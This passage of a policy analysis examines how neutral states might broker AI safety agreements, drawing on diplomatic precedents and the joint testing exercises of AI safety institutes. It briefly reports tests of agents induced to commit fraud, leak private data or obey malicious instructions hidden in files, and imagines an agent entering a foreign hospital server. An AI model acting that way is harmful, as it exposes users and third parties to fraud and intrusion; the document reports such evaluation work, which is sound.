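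The sponsors' stated motive is also documented in this case, and they had identified a real fault in the Swiss summit, which Russia rejected. But Ukraine distrusted the group they formed in response, and neither the summit nor the group got Russia and Ukraine to negotiate with each other. Whitfield warns that states can end up competing within groups formed to support peacemaking.

### How the democracy resolution lost its sponsors

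States can also stop supporting a process without objecting to it. Between 1994 and 2012, the General Assembly adopted 14 versions of a resolution on UN support for new or restored democracies, all without a vote. The number of co-sponsors reached 130 in 2003 but had fallen to 53 by 2011–12. The Assembly then stopped discussing the subject, although it stayed on the agenda for some years.

The resolution had grown out of a series of international conferences, which opened to every UN member in 2000. That same year, Poland and the United States promoted a more selective forum, the Community of Democracies, which invited governments based on their commitment to democratic values. Attendance was similar at first, with 111 governments at the open conference in Benin and 107 at the selective one in Warsaw. The United States co-sponsored the resolution for the last time in 2001. Attention gradually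 moved to the smaller forum, which met more often.

Democracies left before autocracies did, so a general backlash against promoting democracy does not explain the decline very well. Support for a related Assembly resolution on elections also grew, from 88 per cent of voting members in 1990 to almost 99 per cent in 2007. Many governments evidently still liked the aim but preferred to pursue it with different partners.

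A US official said in 2003 that the presence of dictatorships such as Cuba was one reason for limiting involvement, so the American motive is partly documented. Diplomats have given similar explanations in interviews, but for most of the states that stopped co-sponsoring, the motive is inferred from the lists. These states were sponsors rather than brokers, and they complained that the process was too open, unlike critics of the Swiss summit, who found it too closed.

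The UN's AI Dialogue could lose support the same way. If a coalition such as the one behind the Paris Call starts to produce useful test methods, its members may withdraw from the Dialogue without announcing it, by sending their best people to the coalition and junior diplomats to New York.

### The neutrals who stayed in Madrid

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe brought together 35 states, including the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, and made decisions by consensus. Its follow-up meeting in Madrid opened in November 1980 during disputes over human rights and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A group of neutral and non-aligned states, among them Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, tried to find terms both blocs could accept.

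They put forward a draft concluding document in December 1981, days after the Polish government imposed martial law. Western governments refused to continue normal negotiations. The session that began in February 1982 achieved almost nothing, and in March the delegates adjourned until November.

The neutrals continued working and presented a revised draft in March 1983. After more bargaining, and a further compromise from the Spanish prime minister, Felipe González, the 35 states agreed on a final document that September. It provided for a conference in Stockholm, where the states agreed in 1986 to give advance notice of large military exercises and to allow inspections to check them.

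The neutrals had good reason to stay. Both blocs still belonged to the conference, so the neutrals could expect the chance of a deal to recover. The consensus rule also gave countries like Finland and Austria a formal equality with the superpowers that they could not get anywhere else. The neutrals said they wanted to save the process, and it is fairly safe to infer that they also wanted to protect their own voice in it.

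Madrid is an encouraging precedent for AI because the neutrals' draft survived a long breakdown in the talks. But events in Poland caused that breakdown, and neither bloc thought the other controlled the conference. If one of the main powers regarded an AI summit as hostile from the start, brokers would have much less reason to wait for talks to resume.

### Qatar's suspension

Qatar mediated between Israel and Hamas during the war in Gaza, together with Egypt and the United States. On 9 November 2024, its foreign ministry said it had told the parties ten days earlier that it would suspend its efforts if that round of talks failed. The ministry said it would resume them when the parties showed they were willing and serious about ending the war.

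That explanation cites the parties' lack of will rather than a partisan process, so the case fits the usual story of an offended neutral party less well than it might seem to. Reputation still mattered. In April 2024 Qatar's prime minister had said his government was reassessing its role and complained that politicians were exploiting the mediation for narrow interests. Some members of the US Congress were attacking Qatar for hosting Hamas leaders, and according to press reports based on unnamed officials, the US government had also asked Qatar to expel them. The extent of that pressure's effect on the November decision is inferred.

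Qatar was mediating again within weeks, and a ceasefire took effect in January 2025. The suspension may have made no difference to this outcome, since by then Donald Trump had won the US presidential election, his envoy was pressing for a deal before the inauguration, and Israel had badly weakened Hamas and its ally Hezbollah.

Qatar at least withdrew in a way that made it easy to come back, by stating a condition for its return and starting no rival talks. A broker in AI talks that feels used could do the same, for instance by refusing to carry another draft until both governments have answered the last one.

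### Warning signs for AI talks

The absence of a main party is the most serious sign that a process is partisan, since it lowers every broker's chance of a deal. Neither the United States nor China has signed the Call for Control, so a state that wants to mediate between them gains little by signing. The reason for a party's absence makes some difference. Brokers can defend attending a meeting that Washington was free to join, and can keep a place open for it. They had a harder time defending their attendance at the Swiss summit, because the host had not invited Russia.

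A party's absence matters less when the others can act without it, as African governments could on tax, but the others cannot act alone on safety tests for models built in California.

A text drafted by one camp is easier to correct. Organisers can ask who wrote the first version, whether the other side saw it before the drafters' allies did, and whether anyone has changed a sentence that the sponsors cared about. Brazil's small change to the 2023 resolution mattered because Ukraine's supporters had to accept it. Each revision of the French-Mexican text, by contrast, moved it closer to one party. Even when a text is balanced, a government may let it pass and then reject the institution it creates, as the United States did when it voted against the members of the UN's AI panel.

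Brokers may stay in a process they see as partisan when governments tie access to technology to political alignment. In July 2025 Trump ordered his officials to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology to allies and partners. China offers developing countries technology through the new cooperation organisation it leads. A state that needs chips from one power has good reason to attend that power's meetings and sign its texts, whatever it thinks of them, but the other power may then stop believing what it says.

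A country that depends on American export licences is in no position to persuade the United States to accept a deal, so Zartman and Touval's argument about useful bias does not support using it as a broker. Their biased mediators were valuable because they could persuade their friends to accept one. The sign of this problem is that a would-be broker has stopped disagreeing with its supplier in public.

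Organisers of the Geneva summit in 2027 will probably see milder forms of withdrawal before they see a walkout. If the United States or China stays away, India and Singapore may still attend but decline to sign. The Swiss would do better to ask each of them privately which sentence it objected to than to treat them as opponents. A government that did not sign may be the only one the absent power will still talk to.

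## Whether brokers can carry agreement on technical safety standards

A broker needs technical understanding as well as access to both powers. Most would-be brokers build no frontier models, and sceptics doubt that they can contribute much to a technical rule beyond hosting the people who write it. Supporters answer that a state can be good at measuring something it does not make. Sweden never built a nuclear weapon, but its scientists spent two decades working out how to detect other countries' nuclear tests.

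### What negotiators would have to settle

Negotiators would have to decide which AI systems a standard covers. Most proposals use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed thresholds from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ calculations, so the strictest is ten thousand times lower than the loosest. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If developers learned each year to get the same result with a third of the compute, a model that needs $10^{25}$ calculations now would need about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ in two years, and would fall below a limit set at today's level.

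Compute only identifies the models worth testing. Negotiators then need a test that shows whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the results are hard to interpret. A model that fails a biology test probably can't help anyone make a pathogen, but a model that passes may not be able to either, since answering questions is easier than guiding a beginner through laboratory work. When tests are this uncertain, regulators who must prove that a model is dangerous will let through many models that they would stop if developers had to prove safety.

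The two sides also have to agree on who runs the test, how much of the method and the result each side sees, and what happens when someone breaks the rule. Scholefield and colleagues propose letting a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, pause a model's development. No institute has that power over a foreign developer today. A broker could contribute least on enforcement, because imposing a penalty takes power more than expertise.

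### The eight-nation memorandum of 1962

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in October 1958. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests* (1970) records that those talks ended in January 1962 and that negotiations resumed in March in a subcommittee of a new disarmament committee in Geneva. The new committee had five Western members, five Eastern and eight non-aligned, according to a participant's oral history from ADST (2016), an American association that collects diplomats' recollections.

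The nuclear test ban negotiators were stuck on inspections. Distant instruments can detect an explosion in the atmosphere, but an underground one looks much like an earthquake. Western governments therefore wanted foreign inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government said the inspectors would be spies for NATO.

On 16 April 1962 the eight non-aligned members (Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic) proposed a compromise for monitoring a nuclear test ban. The proposal is attached to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference* (1962). Countries would watch for explosions mainly from observation posts they already ran. An international commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, would collect the readings and report anything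 suspicious. If it couldn't determine what had caused a tremor, it would tell the government concerned which points were unclear, and the two would discuss how to settle them, perhaps with a site visit. The commission would then send its assessment to every party, and each would decide for itself what to do about the treaty.

The idea was good because neither power would have had to accept the other's inspectors or take its word. But the eight had fudged the question of visits. They wrote that governments would be obliged to give the commission the facts, and that under this obligation they "could invite" it to the site. The Soviet government concluded that a state could decline to invite the commission. The Americans disagreed, citing the obligation.

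Within three days the Soviet government accepted its own interpretation of the memorandum as a basis for negotiation. The United States and Britain accepted the memorandum as "one of the bases". According to records of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Soviet delegate argued in the subcommittee that the eight had replaced international control posts with national ones, while the American delegate wanted to return to a report on monitoring that Eastern and Western experts had agreed in August 1958. The leaders of the three powers had themselves sponsored the experts' meeting, according to the National Security Archive, an American research institute. The Soviet government later rejected control posts on its territory despite the experts' agreement.

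The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, a confidential cable from May 1962, gives the American view of these manoeuvres. The delegation had spent four weeks asking detailed questions about the memorandum to appear to be seriously exploring the idea without conceding any of the American position. It had also turned the dispute into one over whose interpretation was correct, which deterred the eight sponsors from explaining what they meant. It worried about what would happen if the Soviet side stopped being rigid and drafted a treaty based on the memorandum.

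The eight could have tested whether the powers meant what they said by writing the treaty article themselves. But they would have had to decide whether a government could refuse a visit, and would probably have lost the support of one of the powers. Their silence kept both powers in the discussion but did not narrow the dispute. Britain's delegate later told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the gap was narrow and that the memorandum should be used to bridge it. In November a committee of the General Assembly voted on a two-part resolution, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. One part came from 37 nations, and the other, from Britain and the United States, asked for "effective and prompt international verification". By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering up to three inspections a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven.

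The treaty of August 1963 did not close that gap. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where nobody needed inspectors, and let underground testing continue. The nuclear powers, not the eight, came up with this solution. Kennedy and Macmillan had proposed an atmospheric ban without inspectors in September 1961, and that November the Soviet government proposed a ban covering all three environments, along with a halt to underground tests until the two sides agreed on controls. The eight still deserve some credit for keeping the subject under discussion, since the American delegation felt it had to relate every new move to their memorandum.

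### Sweden's seismologists

Sweden tried a slower approach in 1976, when it persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to set up a group of scientific experts on seismic monitoring, with members from both blocs and a Swedish chair. The group's job was to design a system for exchanging data on tremors. Its mandate did not allow it to judge whether the system would be good enough to verify a ban, the question that had divided the powers in 1962. American and Soviet scientists could therefore take part without conceding anything about inspections.

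The group then tested its designs. In a 1984 trial, stations in 37 countries mostly exchanged short summaries of the signals they had picked up. By a second trial in 1991 they were exchanging the recordings themselves, and a third began in 1995. Negotiations on a comprehensive ban had opened in 1994, so diplomats could use a network that scientists from rival countries had already helped to build and test. They still had to settle the political question of who could order an inspection. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in 1996. It has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but its monitoring stations have detected every North Korean nuclear test.

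The Swedish case is the best precedent for a broker that does not own the technology, but AI differs in two ways. The experts had eighteen years before negotiations began, whereas frontier models change within months. Sweden could also study Soviet explosions from its own soil because seismic waves cross borders, while a dangerous ability in a model on a company's private servers produces no signal that a Swedish laboratory could record. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer does leave traces there, so the precedent fits incident reports much better than capability thresholds.

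### The workshops before the Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists were still uncertain about what was causing the damage, and in 1985 governments had managed to agree only on research. *Moving Forward in International Negotiations*, a briefing paper from QUNO, the Quakers' office at the UN, describes what the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) did before the 1985 agreement and in the two years after it.

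From the early 1980s UNEP brought together states that were ready to regulate, including the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries. It kept holding informal consultations around the Montreal talks, and encouraged delegates to speak frankly and as individuals. Just before the final round, UNEP and the World Meteorological Organisation held two meetings to explain the ozone theory to governments. Scientists sat with the negotiators and discussed what their findings implied. A delegate who wasn't speaking for a government could admit to being unsure about the chemistry, or ask what a cut of a certain size would achieve, without making a concession.

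The shared science also helped inside governments. When officials in Washington considered withdrawing their support during the final negotiations, the chief American negotiator went through the evidence with them and won over several sceptics. But QUNO does this kind of facilitation itself and wrote the paper to encourage it in climate talks, so it has reason to think well of the workshops. Its own account also points to DuPont's support as a cause. The company made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and in 1986 it came out in favour of a global limit and then invested heavily in substitutes. The United States, the largest producing country, was also pressing for a rule, so UNEP was explaining the science to governments that the United States was trying to persuade. A broker on frontier AI would have to persuade the United States itself.

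QUNO also covers the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, on trade in genetically modified organisms, which is closer to AI in one way because the biggest exporters stayed out. After talks collapsed in 1999, the Colombian chair asked each of the five negotiating groups to send two spokespersons to a round table, and the talks recovered in this format. Importing countries won a right to detailed information before they accept a shipment. They could secure this right because a government controls its own ports, but it has much less control over a model that its citizens can download.

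### Shared science on AI

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the closest equivalent to UNEP's shared science. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit. Experts nominated by about 30 governments, including China's, advised on the first edition, which was published in January 2025. A second followed in February 2026. Like the UN scientific panel that Bengio now co-chairs, the report summarises evidence without recommending policy. The American government reportedly declined to back the second edition, though American researchers worked on it.

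Singapore came closer to brokerage in April 2025, when it hosted more than 100 researchers from 11 countries alongside a large machine-learning conference. People from American and Chinese universities attended, as did staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They produced the Singapore Consensus, which sorts research priorities into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and controlling systems once they are in use. The drafters looked in particular for work that rivals would gain from sharing, such as better ways to measure a dangerous ability.

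As in UNEP's workshops, the participants spoke for themselves, which probably explains why they agreed so quickly. No government made a commitment. A list of research topics also leaves out every question the powers disagree on, including who tests whose models. Singapore showed that it can gather the right scientists, which would help in a later negotiation on methods.

### What the AI safety institutes have tested together

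Government institutes have gone further and run tests together. The United States hosted the first meeting of their network in San Francisco in November 2024, according to NIST, the American standards agency. The network does not include China, and its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

For the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on public sets of questions. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model scored 96.4 per cent on school mathematics in the American test, 94.8 in the British and 89.9 in the Singaporean. The three teams shared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and extracted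 the final answer in different ways. After they removed these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2.

If a treaty had imposed a duty on any model that scored above 92 per cent, Britain and the United States would have reported that this model was above the threshold, and Singapore that it was below. If the testers had been American and Chinese, each government might have accused the other of cheating when a software setting had caused the difference.

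Even with shared code, some results still differed. On a reading test, the scores were 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States, mostly because the American team had worked harder on its instructions to the model. All three scores are correct, but they measure slightly different things. Negotiators would have to decide whether a threshold refers to how a model performs for an ordinary user or for someone determined to get the most out of it.

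A second exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages and is reported in full in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The third tested agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates its results to July 2025. The United States did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one strand that gave two unnamed models simulated tools and tested whether they could be induced to commit fraud or leak private information. An agent could pass one task by refusing to commit fraud, for example, and another by ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file.

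UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one of the two models tested behaved safely in at most 57 per cent of tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35 per cent. Two other models, used as judges, disagreed with human markers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, usually because they were too lenient. A standard that relied on automatic marking would therefore pass some unsafe agents. In separate hacking tests, faults in the test computers affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks that the agents failed, so the equipment may have caused some of the failures. The institutes used few tasks and cared more about method than scores, but diplomats drafting a threshold should know how unreliable the measurements are.

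Singapore has no frontier developer, yet it led or helped to lead all three exercises, which is fairly good evidence that such a state can acquire the necessary skill. Belonging to the network is not enough, however. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading the exercises also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Canada, a much richer country, also has no documented record of running a model in any of the three. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose those roles.

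### From safety to measurement

The network's purpose has since narrowed. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year. The new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, and the United States was still listed as a member in July 2026.

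By February 2026 the members agreed that evaluators should set clear objectives, make their work repeatable and state how uncertain their results are. They had not agreed on what to publish and what to keep secret, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They met again in Seoul that July, around the time they completed their first joint guidance, which sets no limits on models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as advice for outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability.

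Adan and colleagues found no joint test by the network after its third. Singapore and South Korea continued testing together. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they tested whether agents leak information during 12 routine office and web tasks. They had noticed this problem in the larger exercise.

This falls short of what researchers hoped for when the institutes were new. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed three overlapping groups and matched each to the standards it could best write. The 11 signatories of the Seoul leaders' declaration would set safety thresholds quickly because they had similar values. A group that included both the United States and China would write rules that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. A worldwide group like the AI committee of ISO and IEC,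 the main international standards bodies, would handle subjects that need broad support, although it works slowly and typically revises a standard only every five years.

Only the like-minded group has really taken shape. Its membership differs from the proposal in that Kenya was added and Germany and Italy have no separate seats, and it has produced guidance on measurement rather than on thresholds. No group of institutes is known to include both the United States and China. The two governments have taken up incidents through the channel they announced in September 2026, which suggests that incidents were a suitable subject for them but that the proposal assigned it to the wrong officials.

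### When to tell a rival about an incident

Suppose states A and B want to notify each other of AI incidents. A has the larger AI industry and fears having to report every test that goes wrong. B wants to hear about anything that might hit its networks. Their diplomats could sign the draft in the middle column within a week, but the one in the right column might take a year.

| | Quick draft | Specific draft |
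|---|---|---|
| What counts | A serious AI incident that may affect the other state's security | An AI system enters or damages a computer in the other state without permission |
| When to report | Promptly | Within 24 hours of the developer's first suspicion |
| What to disclose | Relevant information | Time, computers affected, whether the system has stopped, and a contact |
| What to hold back | Left open | The model's design and any unrepaired security hole |
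| If a state fails to report | Consultations as appropriate | A meeting within ten days, with the developer's logs |

On a Monday, an AI agent being tested in state A gets into a hospital's server in state B and copies nothing. The developer becomes suspicious on Thursday and is certain by the following Tuesday. Under the quick draft, A can decide that the incident wasn't serious, or wait for its lawyers and still claim to have acted promptly. If B's own technicians find the intruder in the meantime, they may take it for an attack by A's government, even though A has kept to the agreement.

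Under the specific draft, A has to call by Friday, four days after the break-in. If the diplomats had started the clock when the developer was certain, A could have waited until the following Wednesday, nine days after the break-in. The five-day difference depends on a few words that a negotiator without technical advice might well treat as a detail.

An early deadline also produces false alarms. Suppose A's developers record 1,000 odd events a year, of which 10 reach a computer in B. Their monitoring software catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. If A reports everything the software flags, B receives about 60 notices a year, and five in six are false. Officials in B will soon stop reading them. If an engineer first spends a few hours checking each flagged case, and this removes nine in ten of the false alarms but also one real case, B receives about 14 notices,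 of which nine are real.

A technically able broker could do this calculation before the diplomats argue about the word "promptly". The broker could also write up twenty imaginary incidents and ask each government in private which ones it would report and which it would expect to hear about. The governments could then write a rule covering the incidents on which their answers match. Differing answers would show the broker which words the governments understand differently, without either side having to reveal a real incident or its general position. A rehearsal with invented incidents would also show whether anyone answers the telephone.

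Vague wording can help states agree. After the Chernobyl accident, governments agreed within months on a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. It requires notice of a release that could matter for "radiological safety" in another country, and leaves the level of radiation undefined, but it lists much more exactly the facts to be sent. States A and B could likewise agree on a precise reporting form and a narrow duty to report, and leave other reports voluntary. A specific draft risks revealing that no terms are acceptable to both states. If A's intelligence services use AI to enter computers in B, A will not sign a text that covers all unauthorised entry. The broker could exclude deliberate operations, but B might then wonder how many "accidents" were really deliberate.

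### Access, secrecy, speed and dependence

Critics of this kind of brokerage say that a state without frontier developers cannot get access to the models. Companies decide who tests their systems before release and how closely, and Adan and colleagues note that testers who see only a model's answers cannot check some important safety properties. The objection is serious for a state that wants to run the tests itself, but less so for one that helps others agree on a method. The institutes found Singapore's error of about six points using an open model that anyone could download. American and Chinese testers could practise on such a model until their results matched, then each test their own country's secret models at home. The method would rule out honest mistakes, but a government could still misreport the result or test a less dangerous version of the model.

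Secrecy is a harder problem. The Soviet government refused inspectors because it thought they would collect intelligence, and a government today would have the same worry about anyone who handles its best model. The tests can also be dangerous, since a good set of questions about making a pathogen is partly a guide to making one. Canada's institute recommends publishing an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding hazardous questions and methods for defeating a model's safeguards, according to UK AISI. That is sensible between friendly states, but rivals would have to take the withheld part on trust. A neutral scientific commission like the one proposed in 1962 could hold it for both sides, if they could agree on its members.

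Technical agreements also go out of date. Seismologists could spend years on one problem because the physics of earthquakes stayed the same. The institutes went from school mathematics to agents in eight months, and then took another year to finish a first guidance document. Negotiators can ease the problem by putting the duty in the main text and the numbers in an annex that experts review every few months. The Montreal Protocol works somewhat like this, since its parties can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. Governments may be reluctant to let experts change what they agreed to, so the two powers would probably want a veto over each change, which would slow the updates again.

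Evaluators may depend on the companies they are supposed to check. If a developer can withdraw access or free computing time, an evaluator has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. In 12 African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others' computers or models had partial independence at most. The sample is small, and the finding follows partly from how the paper defines independence, but the worry is reasonable. Before endorsing any test, a broker state could insist on several years of access, its own computers and the right to publish. Singapore and Britain could afford that. Kenya would need outside money. The institution proposed in the Call for Control might provide it, but that institution does not exist.
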